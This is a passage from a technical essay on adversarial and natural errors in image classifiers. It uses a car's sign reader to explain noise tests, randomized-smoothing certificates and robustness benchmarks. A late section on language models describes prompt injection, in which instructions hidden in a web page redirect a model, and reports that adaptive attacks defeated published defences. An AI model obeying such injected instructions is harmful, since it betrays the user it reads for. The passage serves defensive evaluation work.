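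Neural networks are not linear, so Ford and colleagues checked how well the formula describes them. For each test image, they found the σ at which the classifier got 1% of noisy copies wrong, then searched for the nearest error by repeatedly nudging the image in the direction that most increased the classifier's mistake. They did this on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, which has larger photographs and a thousand classes. Most points lay close to the line for a linear classifier. A CIFAR-10 network trained on adversarial inputs deviated the most, with errors further away than the formula predicted.

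Individual images can depart far from the pattern. For one ImageNet photograph of a panda, the model classified 0.1% of noisy copies as "miniature poodle" at σ = 0.08. From that rate, the formula predicts a poodle error at distance 0.246, but the search found one at 0.189. When any wrong label counted, it found an error at 0.024. The search isn't guaranteed to find the nearest error, so the true distances may be even shorter.

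The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives a bound for error sets of any shape, without assuming a flat boundary. If μ is below one half, the median distance from a *noisy* copy to its nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ). This holds because, of all sets with the same probability, a half-space gains the least probability when widened by a fixed margin. With μ = 1% and σ = 0.1, at least half of the noisy copies have an error within about 0.23, whatever the classifier. For five networks, the measured distances were close to this bound.

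The bound can only show that a classifier is vulnerable. If a classifier is often wrong in noise, it must be close to at least one error. But a classifier that is almost never wrong in noise could still be close to an error everywhere, because finely scattered errors could have very little total probability. The bound also doesn't apply to the clean photograph from which the noisy copies were made. For that photograph, the evidence is the observed fit to the linear formula.

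The link between errors in noise and vulnerability to attack also fails in a known case. Ford and colleagues examined a network for classifying handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset that had been trained on adversarial inputs and resisted small alterations. It was 78.2% accurate with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.3, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network, and 27.5% accurate with "pepper" noise, compared with 81.4%. The network had apparently learned to apply a threshold to the pixels, which removes small changes to black and white digits but does not help against large ones. An engineer who judged the two networks by their errors in noise would have wrongly concluded that the ordinary one was harder to attack.

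Random noise is also a poor substitute for weather. Both training on adversarial inputs and training on noise improved average accuracy on a benchmark of common image corruptions in most of the tests, but they made fog and low contrast worse:

| CIFAR-10 network | Accuracy in the most severe fog | Accuracy at the most severe loss of contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.6% | 85.7% |
| Trained on adversarial inputs | 44.2% | 55.3% |
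| Trained on noise, σ up to 0.1 | 38.0% | 19.4% |
| Trained on noise, σ up to 0.4 | 24.0% | 18.0% |

Hardening the car's sign reader in this way might make the attack leaf less probable and the natural-error leaf more probable. The net effect would depend on how much fog the car drives through.

Noise tests are an easy way to screen claimed defences against attack. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that other researchers had already broken, and none improved accuracy under noise. A defence that leaves accuracy under noise unchanged is suspect, although the MNIST network shows that it may still work.

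### Two spheres

All of these tests used added noise. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) asked whether ordinary errors, without any noise, also imply nearby adversarial ones. They invented a task simple enough for a proof, in which a classifier must determine which of two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3, a point in 500-dimensional space lies on.

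"Adversarial Spheres" trained a neural network on 50 million points to tell which of two concentric spheres a point came from, and found no errors on 20 million more. A directed search still found errors, at an average distance of only 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. The search stayed on the sphere, so every error it found was an input that the task could have produced.

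Gilmer and colleagues prove that, for any classifier with error rate μ on the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error cannot much exceed

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n,

where n is the number of dimensions. With n = 500, an error rate of 1 in 100 gives 0.10, and an error rate of 1 in 10 million gives 0.23. Making errors 100,000 times rarer therefore little more than doubles the distance that a perfectly arranged error set could achieve. Most of a high-dimensional sphere lies near its equator, so even a tiny cap of errors around one pole extends almost to where the typical points are.

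A simpler network in the same work shows how such rare errors can survive training. It squares each of a point's 500 coordinates, multiplies each square by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with 1. The network is right everywhere only if every weight is between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, well over half of the weights were outside this range, but a test on 20 million random points again found no errors. A random point's length is spread over all the coordinates, so weights that are too high and too low cancel out. An attacker can choose a point along a single badly weighted axis, where nothing cancels the error.

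Successful attacks on the spheres can still be prevented. With an unlimited supply of fresh training points, the simpler network learned every weight correctly and made no errors. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that, according to the paper, needs only a modest amount of training to produce a classifier for the spheres that is near-perfect even under attack. *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) starts from an accurate classifier and builds one with proven resistance to attack. On the spheres, however, this resistance covers smaller alterations than the theoretical optimum, and the gap grows as fewer adversarial errors are allowed.

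The sphere theorem assumes that data are spread evenly over a sphere. Photographs and road signs are not, and the theorem's link between error rate and distance to errors fails even on the handwritten digits of MNIST. Gilmer and colleagues constructed two hypothetical error sets for the digits, each with a flat boundary. The set containing 1% of the digits was at an average distance of 6.59, and the set containing 0.01% was at 0.084. The rarer errors were about eighty times closer because the digits vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others. Two real networks also showed closer errors at the lower error rate. A network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an estimated distance of 1.3, while one trained on adversarial inputs had twice that error rate and errors at 5.0. An analyst who knows only a real component's natural error rate therefore cannot use the sphere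 theorem to infer the distance to its errors.

### Randomized smoothing

Engineers can turn noise tests into a real limit on attacks by changing the classifier. In randomized smoothing, the computer makes many noisy copies of an incoming image, runs each through the original network and returns the most frequent label. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proves how much an attacker would have to alter the image to change that label.

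Let p_A be the probability that the original network gives a noisy copy the winning label, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. The vote then stays the same for every alteration smaller than

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

If the other labels together have probability 1 − p_A, we can use that value for p_B, and the formula becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Distance here is again straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each number.

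Moving the image by a distance r shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by r. The proof uses the network consistent with p_A that this shift harms most. That network has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift, and its probability for the winning label falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ). The vote is safe as long as this probability is above one half, which is true when r < σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

Suppose the sign reader gets 99% of the noisy copies of a 30 sign right, with σ = 0.1. The radius is then 0.1 × 2.33 = 0.23, the same number the linear formula gave for a 1% error rate. No change to the image smaller than 0.23 can change the label chosen by the vote, whereas for the original network 0.23 was only an estimate of the distance to the nearest error, and the panda example showed how wrong such an estimate can be. A thin region of errors close to the clean image could change the original network's answer,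 but too few of the noisy copies fall in that region to change the vote.

The same reasoning limits how far an attacker can raise the error rate before the vote changes. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) gives bounds in both directions. If 1% of the noisy copies are wrong, an attacker who moves the image by σ can raise that share to at most 9.2%, and one who moves it by 2σ can raise it to at most 37%. A low error rate does limit an attack in this case, because the bound holds for every network and every image. But this is the error rate on noisy copies of one particular image, and the system must keep adding the noise when it is in use.

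Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it from samples, and this caps the radius. Suppose that all of n noisy copies get the same label. The true p_A could still be slightly below 1, and at a confidence level of 1 − α one can claim only that p_A is at least α^(1/n). The largest radius that anyone can certify is therefore

R = σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

For 100,000 copies and 99.9% confidence, α^(1/n) is about 0.99993 and R is about 3.8σ. More samples help very slowly:

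| Noisy copies, all with the same label | Largest radius at 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.5σ |
| 10,000 | 3.2σ |
| 100,000 | 3.8σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.3σ |

A larger σ increases the radius faster, but it also drowns the image. On 500 ImageNet photographs, Cohen and colleagues report certified accuracy, the share that the vote gets right with a radius at least as large as the one stated. Subtracting it from 100% gives a ceiling for the attack success rate, which includes the photographs that the vote gets wrong or cannot certify even without an attack:

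| Radius | σ | Accuracy without an attack | Certified accuracy | Ceiling for attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 51% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% | 63% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% | 81% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% | 88% |

With 500 photographs, sampling alone makes each of these figures uncertain by up to about 4 percentage points. More importantly, to certify large radii, the engineers had to accept a classifier that was wrong on more than half of ordinary photographs (third column). A car's sign reader has far fewer labels and should do better, but the analyst would still have to raise the probability on the natural-error leaf to lower the one on the attack leaf.

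### What a certificate does not cover

A radius of 1.0 is small. According to Cohen and colleagues, it allows an attacker to change a thousand pixels by 8 steps each on the usual scale from 0 to 255. A sticker that changed a thousand pixels by 100 steps each would have a distance of about 12, four times the largest radius in the table. The guarantee therefore excludes most of the stickers and shadows from the earlier experiments. It also excludes anything that shifts or turns the whole sign.

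How distance is measured also matters. If an attacker can change each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 photograph by 8/255, the altered photograph can be a straight-line distance of 1.7 from the original. A certificate for a radius of 0.5 therefore does not cover this attack, even though 8/255 is less than 0.5. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares certificates for straight-line distance with attacks that had a limit per feature. In every comparison, the share of predictions that survived was higher than the certified accuracy, by up to 30 percentage points. But the survival figures leave out inputs that the detector already got wrong, and the attackers prepared their inputs on a different model. The results are consistent with the certificates, but they do not show how much more a better attacker could achieve.

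Other forms of smoothing suit stickers better. *Filtered-ViT* (2025) explains a method from 2020 in which the network sees only one small block of the image at a time and the blocks then vote. If the image measures h × w pixels, a block s × s and a sticker m × m, the sticker touches at most a share

(m + s − 1)² / (hw)

of the blocks. With an image of 32 × 32 pixels, blocks of 4 × 4 and a sticker of 5 × 5, that is 6.25%. Even if every affected block switched from the winner to the runner-up, the lead would shrink by only 12.5 percentage points, so any larger lead is safe. The guarantee depends on the assumed size and number of stickers, and *Filtered-ViT* notes that such assumptions do not always hold in practice. The method also tends to reduce accuracy on unaltered images.

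Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that a certificate gives a distance within which the label stays the same, but does not show that the label is right. A classifier that returned the same label for every input with probability 0.75 would get a certificate everywhere. An image that an attacker has already altered can also get one, and so can the faded 30 sign if the classifier labels most of its noisy copies as 80. On a test set, engineers know the right labels and can leave out certificates for wrong ones, but the car cannot do this in traffic. Cullen and colleagues add that an attacker who can see the certificates learns where not to look for errors, so they recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

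An attacker can also disable the reader while staying inside the certified radius. The voting procedure abstains if the leading label is not clearly ahead, and Cohen and colleagues note that an attacker can push the vote close enough to a tie to make it abstain often. Abstentions belong under a different event, the loss of the reading, because they do not make the car report 80. Even without an attacker, the ImageNet classifier abstained on 12% of photographs with 100 noisy copies of each, and on 1% with 10,000.

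### Certified results from 2025 and 2026

A main aim of recent work has been to reduce the computation that certification requires. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds in 2019, and *RRISE* (2026) gives a figure of over 1,500 GPU-hours for certifying all 50,000 test photographs. To reduce this, it trains a second network to predict the result of the vote, then uses a one-time calibration to turn the predictions into radii that hold with high probability. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation and reports higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing at nearly ten times the speed. The calculation treats the network as linear near each image, so an analyst who relies on it should check which assumptions about the approximation error the guarantee depends on.

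The same paper's figures for older methods show how much the certificates depend on training. On CIFAR-10, the best older method in the comparison certified 69.8% of photographs at a radius of 0.5 and 29.2% at 3.0 after training on noisy images. Without such training, it certified about 10%, the same as guessing among ten classes. These radii add up the absolute changes instead of their squares, so they can't be compared with those in the ImageNet table.

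*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* proposes certificates that are easier to obtain but give only "marginal" guarantees, which hold on average over inputs rather than for each one. Such a guarantee is enough for an analyst estimating how often stickers cause errors on randomly chosen signs. It doesn't protect against an attacker who chooses the signs, because they may pick those for which the guarantee fails.

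Some researchers obtain larger radii by assuming more. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) adds a limit on how quickly the original network's output can change with its input. *LipNeXt* (2026) uses only such a limit, without noise or voting, in networks with up to billions of parameters. Its certificates are certain, whereas smoothing typically issues up to one false certificate in a thousand, a rate *LipNeXt* calls unsuitable for security-critical uses. In the car's tree, a false-certificate rate of 0.1% would hardly matter beside an attack success rate of tens of per cent, unless attackers could find and target the false certificates.

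*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) applies smoothing to models that take both images and text as input, but it certifies them only against changes to the image, and only the kinds of changes that earlier work covered.

A published radius can also be larger than its proof supports. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) audits a published method that discards some of the noisy copies before the vote. The method's theorem computes the radius from the share of the *remaining* copies that have the winning label, but its proof uses the share of *all* copies that both remain and have that label. Suppose a filter keeps 600 of 1,000 copies and the model labels 594 of those "30". The theorem's share is 99%, which gives a radius of 2.3σ, while the proof's share is 59.4%, which gives 0.24σ. An analyst who copies a radius into a safety case should check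 which share was used to compute it.

### The number in the attack leaf

These results support different kinds of entry for the attack success rate:

| Evidence | Entry | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Natural error rate of 0.001 on the road | Floor: the best attacker succeeds at least 0.1% of the time | Same signs, same definition of an error, freedom to leave signs alone |
| Error rate μ in noise, original network | Expectation: an error at a distance of about −σΦ⁻¹(μ) | Nearly flat boundary |
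| The same error rate, with the isoperimetric bound | Floor: on noisy images, at least 50% success within that distance | Gaussian noise |
| Certified accuracy of a smoothed network | Guarantee: success at most 100% minus certified accuracy | Alterations within the radius, signs that the attacker did not select |

An analyst can't derive a success rate from the estimated distance without knowing how large the attackers' alterations are. If the alterations are much larger than that distance, as stickers usually are, the cautious choice is to enter a success rate close to 1.

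The guarantee has a similar gap. Suppose, with invented figures again, that the car gets a smoothed reader with a certified accuracy of 90%, and that one attack in five stays within the certified radius. For those attacks, the success rate is at most 10%. For the rest, the certificate sets no limit, so the analyst has to allow for 100%. The ceiling over all attacks is

0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.82,

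and the attack leaf gets a probability of at most 8.2 × 10⁻⁷ per sign. That is higher than the 5 × 10⁻⁷ that the analyst assumed from a success rate of 1 in 2, but it also covers attacks that nobody has tried yet. To bring it down much further, engineers would need certificates for alterations the size of a sticker.

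## Do models that make fewer natural errors resist attacks better?

A manufacturer choosing between two sign readers might buy the one with fewer natural errors and hope that it is also harder to fool. Theory alone does not justify this hope, because the natural error rate sets a lower limit on an attacker's success rate but no upper limit. The hope could still be reasonable if, in practice, models that make fewer natural errors also tend to make fewer errors under attack.

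People who link fewer natural errors to better attack resistance may mean that existing models with fewer natural errors also withstand more attacks, that training against one kind of error reduces the other, or that the inputs a model gets wrong by accident show where an attacker could succeed. The evidence is strongest for training, because researchers can train the same network in two ways and compare the results. Comparisons of existing models depend heavily on which models researchers include, and there is little direct evidence about individual inputs.

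### The claimed trade-off

In 2018, Tsipras and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that the two aims can conflict. The argument depends on data that contain both strong and faint clues. As an invented example, suppose that a reader must tell 30 signs from 80 signs. One strong clue is right 95% of the time, and small alterations cannot change it. There are also 10,000 faint clues, each a number that averages 0.03 on an 80 sign and −0.03 on a 30 sign, with a standard deviation of 1. One faint clue is almost useless, but if they vary independently, a reader that adds them all up is right with probability

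Φ(0.03 × √10,000) = Φ(3) ≈ 99.9%.

An attacker who can shift each clue by 0.06 reverses every average, and accuracy falls to about 0.1%. A reader that uses only the strong clue is right 95% of the time with or without the attack. It could do better than 95% on unaltered signs only by using the faint clues, which would make it easier to fool.

Real images may or may not be like this. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists accuracy before and after an attack for the same networks. In its main ranking for the small photographs of CIFAR-10, the attacker may change each of an image's numbers by at most 8/255. The standard test is AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, and the leaderboard lowers a network's score if another attack does better. The newest entries are from 2024:

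| Network | Right on unaltered photographs | Right under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Jacobian regularisation, 2020 | 93.79% | 0.26% |
| Early adversarial training, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Leader, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Adversarial training repeatedly generates adversarial inputs and teaches the network to label them correctly. Networks trained this way improved on both natural and adversarial inputs between 2018 and 2024, so the early ones had not reached a fixed limit on doing well at both. Still, a network's natural error rate is a poor guide to its robustness. The leading network and one trained with Jacobian regularisation, another attempted defence, make natural errors almost equally often, but attacks fail on most photographs against the leading network and nearly always succeed against the other.

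The leader appears to have lost only about one percentage point of accuracy compared with ordinary training. However, it is a much larger network than the ordinary one in the table, and its training included 300 million extra synthetic images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) uses a more demanding comparison, with the best ordinary classifier for CIFAR-10, which is right on 99.5% of photographs. The leader makes over twelve times as many natural errors as that classifier.

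Bunzel also compared robust models with published results for ordinary training of the same network design. The last column below gives the average difference in accuracy on unaltered images, for the models with an exact match:

| Images and attack limit | Robust models | Average accuracy, unaltered | Average accuracy, attacked | Difference from ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per number | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | −7.9 points |
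| CIFAR-10, straight-line distance 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | −4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per number | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | −14.0 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per number | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | −8.5 points |

CIFAR-100 has photographs of the same size as CIFAR-10 but a hundred classes. The top model in its RobustBench ranking classifies 75.22% of the photographs correctly before an attack and 42.66% afterwards. Counting approximate matches as well, Bunzel found only two robust models across all four rankings that were more accurate than their ordinary counterparts, by at most 0.4 points. Current training methods therefore trade some accuracy for robustness, although the trade-off has shrunk and these results don't show that it is unavoidable.

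### Correlations across existing models

*Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) compared 326 ImageNet classifiers and found that the more accurate ones tended to resist attacks better. The researchers used two attacks that follow the network's gradients, one in a single step (FGSM) and one in ten (PGD), with a perturbation limit of 8/255. They divided each model's accuracy under attack by its accuracy on unaltered images. Without this division, some correlation would be almost unavoidable, because natural errors would also count as successes for the attacker.

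This positive correlation contradicts the trade-off that Tsipras and colleagues expected, but not Bunzel's results. Bunzel compared networks of the same design after different training, while Hesse and colleagues compared models that differ in design, size, training data and other ways. A larger network might make fewer natural errors and resist attacks better, even if adversarial training would still make it less accurate on unaltered images.

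*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports tests of adversarially trained models on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with an attack limit of 4/255. Across three networks of one design, with 26, 46 and 104 million parameters, accuracy rose with size from 74.5% to 75.3% to 75.8% on unaltered photographs, and from 43.1% to 47.0% to 49.6% under AutoAttack. But two other models with almost identical accuracy on unaltered photographs, 75.3% and 75.0%, had very different accuracy under attack, 38.8% and 53.6% respectively.

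A positive correlation can also have little practical value. When Hesse and colleagues repeated their tests with AutoAttack, nearly all models without adversarial training fell below 10% accuracy, and the average score across the whole collection dropped from 0.20 to 0.04. The statistically significant correlations stayed the same, but choosing the more robust of two readers helps a buyer little if a competent attacker succeeds against both more than nine times out of ten.

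The mix of models can even determine whether a correlation appears. Hesse and colleagues measured accuracy on corrupted images, such as photographs with low contrast or heavy compression, which is closer to accuracy in bad weather than ordinary test accuracy is. Across all 326 models, it had no statistically significant correlation with resistance to attack (p = 0.84), but the correlation was 0.65 when they included only models like those in an earlier study. The correlation was negative among convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, and positive among transformers, which relate all parts of an image to one another.

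The link looks firmer among networks that all had adversarial training. *Robust NAS under adversarial training* (2024) found that, across 6,466 network designs, accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 correlated fairly strongly with accuracy under severe versions of fifteen corruptions, except contrast. Contrast was also a weak point in Ford and colleagues' tests. A manufacturer comparing only adversarially trained readers could therefore treat good results in most bad conditions as weak evidence of resistance to attacks, but should test low contrast separately.

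Some tests of natural performance may predict resistance to attack better than others. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares models' accuracy under attack with their scores on many benchmarks, including ordinary engineering tasks and measures of how closely a model's behaviour matches people's. A model's average alignment score was only weakly related to its accuracy under attack. A few individual benchmarks correlated strongly with that accuracy, and some correlations changed considerably when the attacker could make larger alterations. Among enough benchmarks, a few will correlate well by chance, so an analyst should check any promising one on models that weren't used to select it.

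### Natural shifts

A manufacturer may also ask whether a reader that works well on one set of roads will work well on another. In 2020, Taori and colleagues compared classifiers on synthetic changes, such as added noise, and natural ones, such as newly collected photographs. They found that robustness to synthetic changes often did not carry over to natural ones.

*Accuracy on the Line* (2021) reports that, across a wide range of models, accuracy after several natural shifts rises roughly in a straight line with accuracy before them. The paper names an exception, which is attacks that can change each input number only up to a limit. Ordinary training gives almost no resistance to these attacks, however accurate the model is, while several other methods give some. A reader that makes fewer errors on German roads will probably make fewer on Austrian ones, but that is no reason to expect stickers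 to cause fewer errors.

Adversarial training can make models worse at handling some natural shifts. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) compares 20 adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones. On corrupted images, the adversarially trained networks were about as accurate as expected from their accuracy on normal photographs. They were less accurate than expected on ObjectNet, which shows objects against unusual backgrounds and from unusual angles. The paper attributes this shortfall to a greater reliance on spurious clues, such as a background that usually accompanies an object.

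For example, a sign reader might learn to associate motorway backgrounds with high speed limits. If adversarial training made it rely more on the background, it could misread a temporary 30 sign at motorway roadworks as an 80. The defence would then make an accident more likely at roadworks, where the map check is also more likely to fail.

Vision-language models have the opposite strengths. These models learn from pictures with accompanying text and can classify an image by comparing it with written labels. Hesse and colleagues made 24 comparisons between such models and ordinary classifiers built on the same image network, using accuracy relative to normal photographs except in the first row:

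| Test | Ordinary classifiers | Vision-language models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on normal photographs | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Sketches, silhouettes and other unusual images | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Corrupted photographs | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| After FGSM and PGD | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| After AutoAttack | 0.09 | 0.01 |

The vision-language models performed as well on unusual images as on normal ones, but they were easier to attack. They may have done well on unusual images partly because their large training collections contain similar pictures, but they also outperformed other models with training collections of similar size.

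Unusual conditions and attacks can also occur together. In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) attacked 706 robust models on both normal images and shifted ones, which were unlike the training data. For models trained on CIFAR-10 to withstand small changes to every pixel value, accuracy under attack was on average 18 percentage points lower on shifted images, with drops of 30 points in fog and 32 at low contrast. Models that were harder to attack on normal images also tended to be harder to attack on shifted ones.

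The model with the highest accuracy under attack on normal images scored 70.7% there and 44.4% on shifted ones, which correspond to attack success rates of 29.3% and 55.6%. If one image in ten is a shifted one, an attacker who strikes at random succeeds in

0.9 × 29.3% + 0.1 × 55.6% ≈ 32%

of attempts. An attacker who waits for fog or some other shift succeeds in about 56%. For the car's attack leaf, an analyst would need to know how attackers choose their moment, even if the weather is the same for everyone.

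Rankings were much less reliable across different kinds of attack. Li and colleagues found that resistance to small changes in every number in an image correlated poorly with resistance to other alterations, such as recolouring or slight bending. One model ranked 70th on the usual attack test but third on an average that also included shifted images and unfamiliar attacks. Stickers and shadows also differ from the usual test, so a high leaderboard rank may be a poor guide to how well a model resists them.

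### What training against one kind of error does to the other

Comparisons in which only the training changes give clearer answers. Hesse and colleagues made several, and the results depend partly on the strength of the attack. Each entry below gives the average before and after the change. The last three columns are relative to accuracy on normal photographs:

| Change in training | Accuracy | Corrupted photographs | FGSM and PGD | AutoAttack |
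|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 0.82 → 0.74 | 0.66 → 0.62 | 0.12 → 0.52 | 0.04 → 0.68 |
| A long modern recipe, A1 | 0.79 → 0.80 | 0.50 → 0.06 | 0.12 → 0.47 | 0.03 → 0.05 |
| More labelled images, transformers only | 0.81 → 0.84 | 0.69 → 0.75 | 0.21 → 0.17 | 0.09 → 0.05 |
| First learning from unlabelled images | 0.81 → 0.84 | 0.67 → 0.73 | 0.16 → 0.24 | 0.07 → 0.07 |

The A1 recipe, which combines longer training with extra image variations and other refinements, nearly quadrupled the score under the simpler attacks, FGSM and PGD, but hardly changed it under AutoAttack. An engineer who tested only with the simpler attacks would have wrongly concluded that the model was hard to attack in general. More labelled images reduced natural errors but made the transformers slightly easier to fool. Only adversarial training gave substantial protection against both the simpler attacks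 and AutoAttack. AutoAttack includes two versions of PGD, so the higher score under AutoAttack in the first row probably reflects a smaller limit on how much the images could be altered.

In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) test models against both random noise and deliberate attacks. They call the probability that a model stays right under random changes "probabilistic robustness", as opposed to worst-case robustness, where an attacker chooses the change. Their benchmark covers 229 trained models, seven image collections and thirteen training methods. Adversarial training improved both kinds of robustness, while training on random noise left accuracy under strong attacks near zero. They conclude that adversarial training generally gives robustness to noise "for free".

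This is true of images that the network already classifies correctly, which are the only ones that Zhang and colleagues count when they measure robustness to noise. An analyst estimating natural errors needs the share of all images. For one adversarially trained network, 83.83% of unaltered images were right, and on average 99.63% of the noisy versions of those images were too, so the share right both before and after noise is 0.8383 × 0.9963 ≈ 83.5%. The same calculation for four versions of a CIFAR-10 network gives:

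| Training | Unaltered | Still right in mild noise | Still right in heavy noise | Right under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 92.6% | 44.6% | 0.0% |
| On random noise | 94.2% | 93.3% | 66.4% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, with PGD | 83.8% | 83.5% | 79.5% | 46.3% |
| Hybrid | 86.4% | 86.1% | 82.4% | 44.0% |

Mild noise changes each pixel value by at most 0.03 and heavy noise by at most 0.12, on a scale from 0 to 1. In mild noise, the adversarially trained network makes more than twice as many errors as the ordinary one, because it makes more errors even without noise. In heavy noise, it makes far fewer errors than the ordinary one. So whether adversarial training also reduces accidents depends on how noisy the camera's images usually are.

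The hybrid method trains on adversarial inputs for which the model also gets many nearby inputs wrong. It lost less accuracy than PGD training in this example, but each pass through the training data took 160 seconds instead of 30.

Noise training looked more promising in earlier work. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proposes training networks to be right under most small changes instead of all of them, which it says eases the trade-off with accuracy and takes much less computation than adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues tested one such method, CVaR, which concentrates on the random changes that cause the largest mistakes. It kept 89.9% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, several points more than PGD training. Its accuracy was 33% under a twenty-step PGD attack, but a different attack reduced it to zero. In their tests, CVaR also took twice as long as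 PGD training.

Training a network to withstand deliberate changes therefore usually makes its correct answers more stable under random ones too, but training for random changes gives little protection against an attacker. Randomized smoothing is a partial exception because it adds a vote over noisy copies of the input, a step these benchmarks leave out.

### Can natural errors show which inputs are open to attack?

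An engineer with a log of every sign the car misread on test drives may want to predict which other signs an attacker could make it misread. Correlations across models between natural error rate and attack success rate cannot show which signs those are, because two models may have the same two rates but fail on completely different images.

The figures from Zhang and colleagues allow a rough check with random noise. For 89.8% of the images that the ordinary CIFAR-10 network classified correctly, it also classified at least 99% of mildly noisy versions correctly. AutoAttack still succeeded on all of these images. An engineer who treated only the remaining 10.2% as vulnerable would have missed about nine in ten of the images an attacker could use.

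The adversarially trained network gives a sharper test, because attacks on it sometimes fail. It classified 83.83% of images correctly before an attack and 46.34% afterwards, so attacks succeeded on

1 − 46.34 / 83.83 ≈ 44.7%

of the images it had got right. But at most 2.0% of those images were wrong in more than 1% of their mildly noisy versions. Even if attacks succeeded on every one of these less stable images, a noise test would have identified fewer than one in twenty of the vulnerable ones.

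Ford and colleagues found a link between errors on noisy inputs and nearby adversarial inputs, so noise tests can still help an engineer decide which signs to examine first. But a sign that passes every noise test may also be vulnerable to attack.

This check uses artificial noise and one small network, so the result could differ for snow, glare or faded paint. To find out, researchers would have to record natural errors on a set of physical signs and then attack the same signs. A natural error on one frame in a hundred might be a better warning than an error caused by artificial noise, because it shows a weakness that real conditions can trigger.

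### Language models

Language models often choose each word partly at random, so the same question can produce a harmless answer a million times and a harmful one the next time. Even a large test may therefore contain no failures. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability that each test query produces an unwanted behaviour. The highest probability observed grows predictably as more queries are tested, and the researchers extrapolate this growth to much larger numbers of queries.

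Their forecasts worked for various unwanted behaviours when the number of queries grew by up to three orders of magnitude. For example, a developer could use ten thousand test queries to forecast risks among ten million. This is useful because the average risk in the small test could look low even when a few queries in the larger set are very likely to cause harm.

Jones and colleagues thus offer a way to forecast natural errors that nobody has yet seen. Like a natural error rate, such a forecast gives only a lower bound on how often attackers can cause errors, since they can write queries unlike any that ordinary users send.

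Fixed security tests have a similar limitation even when every query in them is hostile. In prompt injection, for example, someone hides instructions in material that a language model reads for its user, such as a web page. A fixed test repeats a list of known attacks, but an adaptive attacker changes the attack based on how the defended model responds.

Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, report that strong adaptive attacks defeated all twelve published language-model defences they tested. The defences were meant to stop prompt injection or attempts to get harmful information from a model, and their original evaluations had used fixed or weaker attacks. In one comparison, human testers succeeded in every scenario and the fixed attack in none.

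Later results show a smaller but still substantial difference between fixed and adaptive attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) uses the most successful attack of each type against each defence. On one small model, the average success rate was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On another, the difference was 11.5 percentage points. Adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against some of the defences that did best in fixed tests.

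An attack success rate that is low in a fixed test sometimes stays fairly low under adaptive attacks. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks on three models protected by a defence called DRIFT raised the success rate from 2.6% to 6.4%, from 3.9% to 9.0% and from 0.3% to 1.5%. All three rates more than doubled, but the defence still stopped most attacks. In a few other cases, mainly against defences that were already weak, the adaptive method did worse than the fixed attack, so a tester should try both and keep the higher rate.

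Even a low rate under adaptive attack applies only to the attackers tested. RobustBench has had to revise image classifiers' scores for this reason. One network's accuracy under attack fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when the evaluators added adversarial inputs made using the network it was based on, and another's fell from 18.50% to 7.40% after additional attacks. A carmaker that tests each new sign reader with the same stickers is running a fixed test, and engineers may have trained the reader on those stickers.

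## How should test results change the estimates for both causes?

A test drive gives an engineer a natural error rate for the sign reader. The result may also justify changing the estimated attack success rate, because both rates depend on the same error set. The size and even the direction of the change depend on how the analyst assumes the two rates are linked.

### A natural error rate from cells

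For images, nobody can calculate the integral that defines the natural error rate λ exactly. To estimate it, Dong and colleagues divide the inputs into small regions called cells and add up the errors:

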